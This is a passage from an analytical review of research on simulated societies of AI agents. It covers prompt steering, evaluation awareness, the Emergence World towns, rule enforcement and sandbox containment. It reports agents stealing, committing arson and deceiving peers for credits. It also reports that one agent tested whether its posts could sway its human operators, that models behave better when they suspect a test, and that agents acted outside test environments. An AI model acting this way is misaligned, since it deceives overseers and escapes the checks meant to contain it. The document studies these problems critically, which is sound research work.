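Several of the reruns used old models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini. These reruns are good evidence that the original findings were fragile, but weak evidence about how current models behave.

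### When the agents themselves are the subject

The PIMMUR researchers say their principles do not apply to studies that test only whether a group of machines shows some behaviour, and give Sugarscape as an example. Their review of 39 papers nevertheless included Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape study, which failed the Profile, Unawareness and Realism principles.

That exemption seems too broad, because Minimal-Control matters just as much when the subject is AI. If a prompt tells agents to cooperate, their cooperation is evidence that they follow instructions, but much weaker evidence of what they would do without being told. Companies do give deployed agents instructions, so a researcher may reasonably test what happens when every agent is told to maximise profit. The conclusion then applies to agents with that instruction.

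The unawareness requirement also applies here, though whether agents recognise a test now matters more than whether they recognise a famous theory. Agents must still interact to support any claim about a society, for the same reasons that justify the checks for emergence.

Memory and Profile need a different standard. An agent's memory should resemble that of the deployed agents it represents, even if no human forgets so much. Profile may even need to be reversed, with agents made more alike. A company might deploy a thousand copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, and giving each copy its own life story would hide the risk that they all make the same mistake. Realism should be judged against deployed agents instead of people, which is a question of external validity.

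### Rewriting a prompt for a shared lake

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether five agents will preserve a shared stock of fish. The lake starts with 100 tonnes. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. The left-hand column below shows a steering prompt, split into sentences.

| Steering prompt | Problem | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
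| "This is a study of the tragedy of the commons." | Names the experiment | Leave out |
| "You care deeply about your community." | Gives every agent the character that produces the result | Leave out |
| "Greedy fishers will ruin the lake for everyone." | Condemns a choice before the agent makes it | "Fish left at the end of the month double, up to 100 tonnes. If none are left, none return." |
| "Take only your fair share." | Prescribes the result | "Choose how many tonnes to catch, from 0 to 20." |
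| "Work with the others to agree on a quota." | Prescribes the institution | "You may send the other four agents a message before you choose." |

The PIMMUR audit's Minimal-Control rule can be used to identify prompt sentences that suggest the result. A sentence is suspect if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. In a fishing simulation, for example, agents need to know how much they may catch, but an instruction to be fair is not necessary for play.

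The neutral version leaves the agents to work out what catch is sustainable. If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 tonnes remain and the lake returns to 100. If each catches 12 tonnes, only 40 remain, and they grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents would need 60 tonnes to repeat their catch, but the lake has only 40. A group that avoids this without a hint gives stronger evidence that it can work out a sustainable catch than a group that follows the steering prompt.

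Even a neutral prompt contains some suggestion. Agents may take the upper limit of 20 tonnes as a normal catch, and a message channel encourages them to negotiate. A capable model will also recognise the tragedy of the commons, the overuse of a shared resource, from the rules alone. The researcher can at least measure the effect of the wording by adding a reversed prompt, such as "Catch as much as you can", as the PIMMUR paper did with the telephone game. If the lake survives under the neutral prompt but collapses under small changes in wording, the result is weak evidence of a stable tendency in the agents.

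### Models that recognise a test

Recognising a particular experiment is a special case of *evaluation awareness*, an agent's recognition that someone is testing or studying it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment, including coding sessions and ordinary chats. They then showed each model a transcript and asked up to five questions about where it came from. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test:

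P(eval) = (*v₁* + … + *v_K*) / *K*

Here *K* is the number of questions, and each *v* is 1 if the model answered "evaluation" and 0 if it answered "deployment". Four "evaluation" answers out of five give a score of 0.8.

Li and colleagues rated the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest, so later models will probably do better.

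The scores also depended on which model had written the deployment transcripts, a factor that explained 11.25% of the variation in one part of the study. All the judges rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. In a mixed population, where agents read messages from several models, the way an agent's neighbours write may therefore affect how real its world seems.

Li and colleagues tested whether models can recognise an experiment when prompted, but not how often they do so unprompted. On that question they cite earlier work, including a study by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower bounds on how often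 the models recognise a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it.

Most simulated societies are much easier to recognise as artificial than these transcripts. An agent foraging on a grid can easily tell that its world is simulated, but it may not suspect that anyone is judging its conduct, and that suspicion is the more serious problem. *Value Leakage* (2026) grades evaluation awareness with a scheme that counts any remark about a "simulated environment" or "sandbox". This may suit a test disguised as office work, but in a grid world it would flag agents that had merely described their surroundings.

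### Why good behaviour is harder to establish

Suppose an agent suspects a test in a fraction *q* of its decisions. It behaves well with probability *g* when it suspects one and with probability *d* when it doesn't. The rate of good behaviour that the researcher observes is

*qg* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Suppose an agent recognises the experiment 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8), behaves well 99% of the time when it does (*g* = 0.99), and behaves well 70% of the time when it doesn't (*d* = 0.70). The simulation would show good behaviour 93.2% of the time, but in real use, where the agent suspects nothing, the rate would be 70%. A researcher with only the simulation's records could not distinguish this agent from one that behaves well 93.2% of the time everywhere.

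Capabilities are harder to fake than good behaviour. Agents that invent a working trade system have shown that they can, whatever they believed about the experiment. A model that recognises a test may still underperform on purpose or exploit some feature of the test, so a failure is ambiguous, but a success is strong evidence once the researcher has ruled out cheating. Good behaviour is ambiguous even when agents show it, because an agent that recognises the test can produce it just by knowing what its testers would approve of.

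Bad behaviour in a simulation is also ambiguous evidence. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it realises that its actions have no real consequences. When GPT-4o killed its neighbour for energy in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, it may have treated the situation as a game in which attacking a rival is an ordinary move. The attack shows that the model will kill in some circumstances, but how often it does so in the simulation may be a poor guide to how often it would elsewhere.

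Comparisons between conditions are safer to interpret than absolute rates. In Emergence World, for example, Claude agents committed crimes only in the mixed world. The unmixed world was just as artificial, so recognising the simulation does not by itself explain the difference. Recognition could still explain part of the difference if the disorder in the mixed world made it seem more like a game.

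### What the remedies leave unsolved

To check whether a model is reproducing a result it has read about, a researcher can disguise a classic experiment by changing its story and vocabulary while keeping its structure. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, which suggests that the model was reproducing the known result. Another effect never appeared, and one depended on whether the model agreed to take part. The paper tested seven types of experiment but not yet its planned designs with several agents on a shared channel, such as groupthink, so its results don't directly show how well a disguise works in a simulated society.

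Disguising an experiment may also change the task, so if an effect disappears, it is hard to know why. Once researchers publish a disguised version, later models can learn it from their training data. Experimental economists avoid deception partly because participants who expect it stop believing instructions, and models trained on text about disguised tests could likewise treat instructions as unreliable.

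The PIMMUR paper suggests using models trained only on historical texts, which should not know about experiments devised later. One such model, Talkie-13B, has a cutoff around 1930. These models could help separate recall from other causes of a pattern, but nobody deploys them as agents, so they help little with questions about the agents that companies use.

Researchers can also ask agents afterwards what they thought the study was about. This is easy, but the question itself implies that there was a study, and the agent may not answer honestly. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. In a long run, a TerraLingua agent also remembers so little that at the end of its life it may be unable to report what it suspected 80 steps earlier. It would be better to save the agent's full prompt at several points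 and question copies of the agent, keeping the questions out of the simulation.

With an open model, researchers can also intervene on its internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness also changed safety-relevant behaviour. TerraLingua's model is open, so its researchers could suppress those signals and see whether the agents still share energy. The main uncertainty is whether suppressing them would change only the agents' awareness of the test.

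Comparing simulated agents with agents in ordinary use addresses the problem most directly, because it provides an estimate of *d*. In the Californian community of 239 agents, for example, 虎嗅网 reports that one resident's agent put invented details into a personal introduction, and that a single forum account posted under two agents' names. A simulated version of the community could test whether agents fabricate as often when their owners are fictional. But researchers would need access to private records, and the same models and instructions in both settings. The method also can't be applied to agents that are about to starve, because ordinary use has no equivalent situation.

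## Rules stated in text and limits enforced by the world

An agent that behaves well in a simulated society may be obeying a rule, or it may have had no means of breaking one. In TerraLingua, an agent can take a neighbour's energy because no rule forbids it and the environment allows it. But it can't edit a text marker from across the grid, even if it intends to. Researchers need to know which kind of limit an agent faced before they interpret its behaviour.

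A *stated rule* is a prohibition or duty given to agents in words, which they can break. An *enforced limit* is built into the software and blocks an action whatever the agent decides. Some worlds also use a *refereed rule*, where a language model reads what an agent is trying to do and determines what happens.

Suppose agents in a simulated town may not enter the granary at night. If this rule is only a sentence in the prompt, an agent can walk in anyway, whereas code can enforce it by rejecting the move. If another model acts as referee, an agent might write that it climbs in through a window, and the referee decides whether there is a window.

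| Kind of rule | Who can break it | How predictable it is | What it lets a researcher measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Any agent that has the means | Varies with the model, the wording and the situation | How often agents obey, and how they treat those who don't |
| Enforced limit | No agent, unless the code has a gap | The same conditions always give the same result | How agents plan and bargain within the limit |
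| Refereed rule | An agent that can talk the referee round | The same attempt may succeed one day and fail the next | What agents try when nobody has listed their options, mixed with the referee's own habits |

### A language model as referee

The best-known referee is the *game master* in Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). The name comes from the storyteller in tabletop games such as Dungeons and Dragons.

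*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) describes the loop between the agents and the game master. Each agent receives an observation and produces an action. The game master reads the actions, writes event statements that determine what happened in the simulation, and sends the agents new observations. It also moves the clock forward and updates the *grounded variables*, quantities with a definite value, such as how much money each agent has.

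Using a game master saves researchers from having to program a whole town. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) explains that the game master can improvise the open-ended details while the designer codes only the mechanics that matter to the research question. For example, a researcher studying theft might write code for the money and leave doors, weather and gossip to the game master.

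Researchers need to distinguish carefully between rules stated in text and limits enforced by the world. An agent might announce that it is taking five coins from a merchant who has three. If code keeps the count, the agent gets three at most. If the count exists only in the story so far, the game master may well hand over five. An agent can also include an unestablished fact in its action, for example by writing that it takes the coins "while the merchant sleeps" when nobody has said that the merchant is asleep. A strict game master would reject this and a lenient one would accept it, so the number of successful thefts depends partly on the game master. If the same model plays both roles, the agent and game master may also share assumptions about how a theft usually goes.

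A researcher can estimate how much the referee affects the results by submitting the same attempted action many times and counting the different rulings, or by changing the referee's model while keeping the agents the same.

### Gates, energy and votes in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues use all three kinds of rule in Emergence World. Their agents live in a town with more than 40 locations, and everything an agent does, including speaking, is a *tool call*, a request to the software to carry out a named action. About 30 tools are always available. Another 40 or so appear when the agent's recent reasoning suggests that they are relevant. Up to 50 more depend on conditions that the software checks:

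- **Location:** an agent must be at the town hall to vote, at the library to do research and at the police station to file a complaint.
- **Event:** an agent can accept an invitation only if there is one.
- **Consent:** some joint activities require the other agent to have agreed.

If the condition fails, the software blocks the call, and no amount of argument from the agent changes that.

According to the catalogue of the 60 most-used tools, the consent condition does not apply to hugging, flirting, punching or querying another agent's memory. These actions require only that the two agents be in the same place. The catalogue also lists no location condition for voting, which conflicts with the main description.

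Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it has none left. To recharge, it must be at home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days, the agents present their recent achievements at a place called Victory Arch and vote on who deserves a grant of credits. An agent can also give credits away, beg for them or steal them. Besides energy, it must maintain its knowledge, self-care and influence.

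Agents can vote to amend the constitution, register a new tool, create an agent or delete one. A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it, counting the proposer. In a town of ten, the proposer needs six other supporters. If only living agents count, a proposal in a town with three survivors needs all three, since two would be 67%.

The software counts the votes, but a language model called the Town Hall Administrator carries out the result. Another hidden model decides whether a blog post is good enough to count towards its author's influence. The administrator made at least one serious error. In the mixed town, it marked a proposal to create a new agent named Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for Lux. They passed a welcome protocol and published a letter telling the newcomer that a fourth member would improve the group's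 tolerance of faulty or dishonest members. If an agent in that town spoke of Lux as real, it was repeating the official record.

Across the five towns of the main study, the agents added 59 articles to their constitutions but only two tools to the software. The tools were narrow utilities for scanning and auditing, and neither prevented any action. The agents' laws were therefore stated rules, like the ones they had started with, and Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether the agents followed them.

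### Forbidden in words, available as tools

Every agent's prompt describes physical violence as "criminal" and theft as "illegal" and "risky". The arson tool's description calls it "an extreme criminal act". The software still lets an agent punch or rob anyone nearby and set fire to any building next to it. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create what they call "genuine moral dilemmas".

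The prompt also contains text that could encourage crime. The sentence that calls violence criminal also lists punching and intimidating as ways to restore influence, which every agent needs. The arson tool's description tells the agent to use it only if its character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like guidance on playing a character than a ban. Anchor, the conflict mediator, has instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and the suggested methods include physical confrontation. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is supposed to take what it can. An auditor applying PIMMUR's Minimal-Control principle would probably mark several of these as steering. All the towns shared the same text, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them, but it probably raised the number of crimes.

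The mechanics favour theft as well. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, which is more than three times an agent's starting money. The software then automatically moves the thief home, where agents recharge. But the victim and any bystanders learn who did it, so deterrence depends on how the other agents respond.

Arson closes a building to everyone for four hours. Because many tools work only in certain locations, a fire at the library stops all research there, and a fire at an agent's home keeps that agent from recharging.

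Stated rules can also be unclear in ways that code can't, because software either carries out a call or doesn't. Akkil and colleagues list deception and hoarding among the town's explicit prohibitions, but none of the five founding articles they print forbids either, and elsewhere they classify deception as misconduct that breaks no explicit rule. The articles also contradict each other. Article 2 makes silence a violation of civic duty, while Article 3 permits silence and condemns stagnation.

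### Five towns

For the main study, Akkil and colleagues ran five towns for 15 days with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model. The mixed town had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. All five towns had the same roles, starting conditions, prohibitions and tools. The crime totals come from the researchers' post on the company's site and, like the other figures, describe one representative run per town.

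| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals, mostly approved | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | None, although agents made proposals | 0 |
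| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any town, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

A low crime count does not mean that a town is doing well. Agents in the GPT-5-mini town hardly harmed one another, but they also failed to do what was necessary to stay alive. The prompt warned them in capital letters that they would die at zero energy, and the simulation enforced that limit even if they ignored the warning. Akkil and colleagues label this town "dysfunction", a category they define as having an intact population. But they define collapse as fewer than half the agents still operating, and by that definition the GPT-5-mini, Grok and mixed towns all collapsed.

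Violence doesn't explain the deaths either, since all ten Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes. A follow-up study with newer models offers a better explanation for the Grok agents' deaths. According to a Bulgarian press report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the follow-up's Grok-only town also ended on its fourth day, when the agents had used up their energy after failing to cooperate. Agents can beg for credits and depend on their peers' votes for new ones, so a failure to cooperate is enough to end a town.

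The voting rule may have contributed to the Claude town's 98% approval, which Akkil and colleagues count as rubber-stamping. A proposal passes automatically once six agents have joined the proposer. If the supporters vote first, the three remaining agents have no chance to object, and the recorded vote is six in favour and none against. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, as one would expect if most votes ended this way. Keeping each vote open until everyone had taken part would show whether the slower agents would have objected.

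The prompts also influenced the town's laws. On the first day, its agents passed twelve measures, including an "Inaction Tax" proposed by Flora, the resource strategist. Flora's role description says that the economy should "punish inaction and reward impact". The tax is therefore a weak example of an emergent institution, though the other agents' willingness to vote for it is slightly better evidence of emergence.

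Fortune's report on the results, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), called Claude the safest in its headline, but Akkil and colleagues say they did not design the study to rank models. They chose cheaper variants of each company's models because running them continuously for 15 days is expensive, and newer models have since replaced all four. The follow-up, released in September 2026, used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The five towns are better evidence that the same rules can produce very different societies than of how any current model behaves.

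### Does an agent's conduct depend on its neighbours?

Akkil and colleagues' most ambitious claim, about the mixed town, is that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms around it. They call this effect *normative drift*.

They compare what share of each model's actions were violations in its own town and in the mixed one. The share fell from 4.6% to 0.4% for Grok agents and from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents. It rose from 0.4% to 0.5% for GPT-5-mini agents and from zero to 0.04% for Claude agents.

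The Claude figure, the one that alarmed people, represents three acts by one agent, the risk researcher Kade. Kade had taken 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a violation. In the mixed town it lived alongside Flora, a Gemini agent that repeatedly set fire to buildings. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The study's definition of crime covers punches, thefts and arson, so the threat doesn't count. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations.

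With so few events, chance could explain the difference between the towns. Kade had one such episode in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. At that rate, the 1,826 actions Kade took in the Claude town would contain 0.44 episodes on average, and the probability of seeing none is *e*^−0.44, or about 64%. The nine other agents in the Claude town also had no episodes, which makes the contrast stronger. But if each of them took as many actions as Kade did there, and the true rate was one episode in 8,168 actions, as it was for the two Claude agents in the mixed town, a town of ten would still have no episodes about 11% of the time.

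Even if the difference is real, drift may be the wrong name for it, because an agent with exactly the same dispositions in both towns could have produced both records. Nobody in the Claude town burned Kade's home, so Kade had no occasion to retaliate there. In the company's post, Akkil and colleagues suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. If Kade had learned a norm, one would expect it to go on stealing or to rob someone who had done it no harm, but it did neither.

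Grok's tenfold drop is much larger, but the agents being compared had different roles. In the Grok town, Grok agents filled all ten roles. In the mixed town, they filled only three, and Gemini agents filled Flora and Anchor, the two roles whose instructions most encourage pressure and confrontation. In the Grok town, Flora and Anchor both joined in the violence within the first 90 minutes. A fair comparison would use only the three roles that Grok filled in both towns.

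Akkil and colleagues argue that violation rates depend on the model, not the role. Their figures for the mixed town are hard to reconcile with this claim. Flora, Mira and Anchor all ran on Gemini, yet violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's. Flora and Mira together committed 216 of the town's 237 violations in this count.

The paper also attributes Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority" around it, but praises the Claude agents for doing research while exposed to a "high-violation majority", even though both phrases refer to the same ten agents. If neighbours are described as low-violation whenever a rate falls and high-violation whenever one rises, no result could count against the theory.

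If the theory is right, an agent's violation rate should rise and fall with the average rate of its nine neighbours. In a single-model town, that average is roughly the model's own rate. For the mixed town, it can be calculated from the published rates for each agent.

| Model | Its own rate: single-model town → mixed town | Its neighbours' average rate: single-model town → mixed town |
|---|---|---|
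| Gemini | 5.3% → 4.2% | 5.3% → 1.3% |
| Grok | 4.6% → 0.4% | 4.6% → 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% → 0.5% | 0.4% → 1.6% |
| Claude | 0% → 0.04% | 0% → 1.7% |

All four models moved in the predicted direction, so the claim is more coherent than its wording suggests. The mixed town was calmer than Grok agents were used to and rougher than Claude agents were used to. But chance would tend to produce the same pattern, because an unusually high rate is likely to be lower when measured again, and a rate of zero can't fall. The sizes of the changes don't fit the claim well either. Gemini agents had much calmer neighbours in the mixed town but barely improved, and the increases for Claude and GPT-5-mini were tiny.

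Another piece of the evidence has a simpler explanation. Akkil and colleagues report in the company's post that crime in the mixed town, which had risen quickly, levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes. Mira, one of the two main offenders, cast the deciding vote for its own removal, probably in this town, since nobody died in the Claude or Gemini towns. Akkil and colleagues attribute the levelling off to either saturation or growing restraint, and they call the crime curve the "empirical anchor" of their observation about drift.

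A better test would keep one agent and its role fixed and change only its neighbours. A researcher could put Kade, running on Claude, among nine peaceful agents in some runs and among three, six or nine violent ones in others, repeating each setup several times. To separate retaliation from drift, a scripted arsonist could burn Kade's home in the peaceful town too. If Kade steals from the arsonist and then goes back to normal, it was retaliating. If it begins robbing innocent neighbours, and does so more often in more violent surroundings, that would support the claim of drift.

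### What enforcement would remove

If the designers had left out the tools for punching, theft and arson, all five towns would have recorded no crimes, and the Gemini agents would have looked as law-abiding as the Claude agents. Kade would have had nothing to retaliate for. When a world enforces every rule, the order comes from its programmers and isn't evidence of how the agents would otherwise behave. Leaving the rules unenforced lets researchers see what the agents would do, but it also allows the agents to do things that nobody should let them do.

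A halfway measure is to leave the tool in the list, block every call and log the attempts. This would record an agent's first attempt to steal. But the agent would soon learn that stealing never works, and the town would have no victims, no retaliation and no reason to pass a law against theft. The log would also become less informative, since an agent may stop trying because the tool is useless and not because stealing is wrong.

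It is better to decide which actions to block by where their effects fall. A punch in Emergence World only changes entries in a database, so the software can allow it. A payment from a real bank account, a message to a stranger or a program running on someone else's computer would affect people outside the simulation, so the software should block these actions whatever the agent has been told. Emergence World roughly follows this division. It lets agents commit simulated crimes but runs their code in a sandbox and restricts their internet access.

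Some actions are hard to classify, such as posting on the town billboard, which looks purely simulated even though the human operators read the posts. Akkil and colleagues report that Mira began testing whether its posts could influence the operators' beliefs. The software would have registered only an agent posting text, which is what the billboard is for.

### The case for hard limits, and badly specified gates

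Akkil and colleagues conclude from their simulated towns that real deployments should not rely on instructions and training alone for protection. They base this partly on theoretical work by others. Wolf and colleagues (2024) proved, under their assumptions, that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt of limited length can bring it out. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argued that no general procedure can decide whether a text has a forbidden meaning. Ball and colleagues (2025) showed that filtering harmful prompts is computationally intractable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

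Akkil and colleagues conclude from this that a prohibition in a prompt may fail under enough pressure, whereas a gate in the software does not depend on the agent's reasoning. The gate checks each call before it reaches the tool and blocks it if the conditions are not met. The researchers recommend gates as one layer of protection, alongside the model's training, governance by the agents and monitoring from outside. Stronger gates would require a signed authorisation for each call, or a machine-checked contract on what a tool may do with its inputs. The researchers go further in the company's post, calling for formally verified safety architectures, meaning software mathematically proven to meet its specification.

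The argument is sound for actions with conditions that a program can check, but less persuasive as an interpretation of the five towns. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues establishes that a dangerous prompt exists, but not that an agent's neighbours will find it by chance. The Claude agents had the same criminal tools as the other agents and only stated rules to stop them, yet they used none of those tools in their own town for 15 days. That is some evidence that stated rules can work for a while with some models, but not enough to justify relying on them where failure would be dangerous.

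A gate's weak point is its specification. Let *G*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the gate allows action *a* in world state *s*, and let *H*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the action would do harm, with both 0 otherwise. The gate is safe if *G* is 0 whenever *H* is 1. A formal proof can show that the software computes *G* correctly. But people have to choose *G*, and if they misjudge which actions are harmful, software that computes *G* correctly will apply their mistake every time.

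In Emergence World, for example, the payment gate checks that the sender has enough credits. Suppose an agent with credits to spare tells its neighbours that it has none and is about to shut down, a trick that Akkil and colleagues confirmed even in the crime-free Claude town. If the neighbours have enough credits and pay, the fraud succeeds even though the gate works correctly. To stop it, the gate would have to detect the lie. It could detect a false statement about a balance, because the software records the balance, but it couldn't detect most other lies. A gate that judges the meaning of messages runs into the same difficulty that Glukhov and colleagues raised against filters.

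Voting has a similar gap. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes the follow-up study, in which researchers exposed seven towns to events such as phishing and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. A 70% threshold protects an agent from a small hostile group, but not when most of the town believes the same false story.

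Gates also have to keep working when new tools are added to the software. If a town in Emergence World approves a proposal for a new tool, a language model called the Code Review Agent inspects the code for bugs and security holes. The Town Hall Administrator, the model that announced the arrival of Lux, then makes a final check and registers the tool for general use. So two referees decide what new powers the agents get, which is the decision that most needs a hard limit. Only two tools went through this process across all five towns, too few to tell whether the referees would stop a dangerous one.

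## The boundary between the simulated world and the real one

If the referees in Emergence World approved a dangerous tool, its effects would stay inside the town as long as nothing there could reach the outside. Keeping a simulation closed in this way is called *containment*. It requires keeping agents' actions from reaching real systems, such as a company's server or a stranger's inbox. Researchers must also block or record any outside influence on the agents, or they may credit the agents with something a person typed.

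Leaks from the simulation into the real world can harm people who have nothing to do with the experiment. Leaks in the other direction seldom harm anyone, but they can make the results worthless. Researchers are also more likely to miss them, because nobody outside the experiment has a reason to complain.

### Four degrees of openness

Researchers can open a simulated world to the real one in steps. Each step adds some realism but makes the simulation less safe or makes it harder to trace a behaviour to its cause.

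| Degree of openness | Gain in realism | Cost in safety | Cost in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | None beyond what the designers built | Lowest, though the software may have gaps | Low, since every event comes from the agents, the software or the experimenter |
| Recorded outside data, replayed | Real weather, news or web pages | Small, since researchers can inspect the material first | Low, since researchers can repeat the run without a given item |
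| Live data that agents can only read | Events that nobody selected, and free searching | Requests leave the simulation, and web pages may contain text meant to mislead agents | High, since an outside event may explain any change in behaviour |
| Power to act outside | Real consequences and real responses | Any mistake can hurt someone | Highest, since agents and outsiders react to each other |

The research version of TerraLingua was fully closed because its agents could act only on the grid. The Californian community of 239 agents had the fourth degree of openness because real people went to meet one another on the agents' recommendations.

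An agent with read-only web access can still affect the world outside the simulation. To run a search or open a page, it has to send a request, which may contain words the agent chose. Opening some links also triggers an action, such as confirming a subscription.

A live news feed makes it hard to identify what caused a change in a simulated town. If news of a riot arrives on day six and thefts double on day seven, the researcher can't tell whether the news or a local quarrel was responsible. Recorded news lets the researcher run the town ten times with the report and ten times without it. The recorded news should be more recent than the models' training data, which might otherwise include what happened next.

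### Live feeds in Emergence World

Emergence World's live weather and news and restricted internet access place it at the third degree of openness, provided that the restrictions stop agents from posting, buying or changing anything outside the simulation. However, Akkil and colleagues describe the environment as "not a sandbox" when they compare it with Smallville and Project Sid.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly attribute long-term behaviour to any one process inside the town while live feeds are on. Switching the feeds off leaves only the variation from the language models. In the main study, they gave all five towns the same schedule of weather and news, so worse news in one town can't explain its crimes. But the shared schedule does not control what each agent looks up.

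Internet access could also let agents read about their own experiment. Akkil and colleagues link to their agents' blog posts, which are on a public website. In a later run, an agent might find those posts, or press reports about the earlier towns' crimes, and learn which behaviour attracts attention.

Much of the realism the researchers want doesn't require a live connection. Their platform can stage phishing attacks, sudden scarcity and infrastructure failures, and an agent has no more warning of a staged event than of a real one. Recorded data, like live data, also supplies events the researchers would never have thought of, provided nobody picks out the interesting days. For most questions about social behaviour, recorded data therefore seems the better choice.

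### Permeability

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use *permeability* to mean the extent to which developments inside a sandbox can influence the outside, and vice versa. They focus mainly on *sandbox economies*, sets of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Automated trading programs are thought to have triggered the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse. The researchers warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy if the boundary were permeable enough.

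One of their proposals is to give agents a separate currency, which would partly insulate the rest of the economy. Emergence World's ComputeCredits could serve this purpose as long as nobody can exchange them for real money. An agent that stole ten credits would then do no financial damage outside the town.

Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish economies that someone builds deliberately from those that emerge as companies deploy agents. No single actor controls the permeability of an emergent economy, because it depends on many people's choices. A research team can set the permeability of its own testbed, but it loses some of that control when it lets outsiders bring their own agents.

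Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", because agents need to deal with people and ordinary businesses. This is true of an economy meant to do work for people, but a testbed is meant to produce knowledge, so it can be useful even when almost completely sealed. They also expect that higher-risk industries may require agents to pass through an impermeable sandbox first. Even that sandbox has to let results out for researchers to read, and an agent may try to use the opening, as Mira did with its billboard posts.

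### Worlds whose inhabitants know nothing of the outside

Jake Cannell proposed a much stricter form of closure in a 2022 essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. A *simbox*, short for simulation sandbox, is a game-like world for testing whether a proposed AI design is capable and altruistic. Agents grow up, learn everything they know and usually die inside the simbox. They have no computers and no words for computation or simulation. Magic replaces technology, so researchers can see whether agents discover great powers and what they do with them.

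By default, little or nothing leaves a simbox except a score. Cannell sees little risk in letting people watch the agents but more in letting people take part, because human players bring their own motives.

An agent with no concept of a computer is unlikely to plan an escape from one. Cannell is more worried about religion, because agents who believe that a god will judge them after death have a reason to behave well whatever their real dispositions. This belief is a form of evaluation awareness, so the designers would need to give the agents a culture in which no god rewards altruism.

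Agents built on today's language models can't meet these conditions, because the models learned from the internet before the simulation began. Sealing the world doesn't remove that knowledge. In Smallville, for example, an agent mistook its neighbour Adam Smith for the economist. Cannell advises against putting an agent that has absorbed much of the internet into a simbox, mainly because its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test. Such an agent might also be hard to contain if it were very capable.

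Training a model only on old texts, as was done with Talkie-13B, would help less than one might expect, because those texts still describe scientific experiments and the Last Judgement. If developers removed much more text, the agents would lose the command of language that makes them interesting. Cannell's simplest simbox also uses a language model to generate the world, and that model could introduce modern ideas into what the agents observe.

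Even if agents could start out ignorant, their simbox results might not hold in real use. A simbox tests a design, which developers would then train on real-world data before using it. The results would hold only if good conduct comes from the design and survives the new data. Much of current language models' conduct seems to come from training, so developers would learn little from a simbox about the agents that companies deploy.

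### A boundary needs testing

In July and August 2026, AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had acted on real systems outside their test environments. Researchers should therefore verify that a simulation's boundary holds before they rely on it.

A clean record is weak evidence that a boundary works. Suppose a test environment has had 40 runs without a breach. If each run independently has a probability *p* of a breach, the chance of no breach in 40 runs is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 7.2%, so the record is compatible with a breach rate of one run in 14. A more capable model may also find a gap that earlier models missed.

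Researchers should test the boundary directly. Before a run, they can replace an agent with a simple program that uses every tool the agent has to try to contact a computer the researchers own. If any message reaches that computer, the boundary has a gap. During the run, a separate system that the agents can't alter should record every outgoing connection. In a world like Emergence World, where agents can add tools, researchers need to repeat the test each time a tool is added.

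### People behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, shows what happens when outside input goes unrecorded. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Posts about machine consciousness and a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism drew worldwide attention. The agents belonged to real users and posted on the real internet, so Moltbook wasn't a simulation, but many people took it as evidence of what AI agents do when left to themselves.

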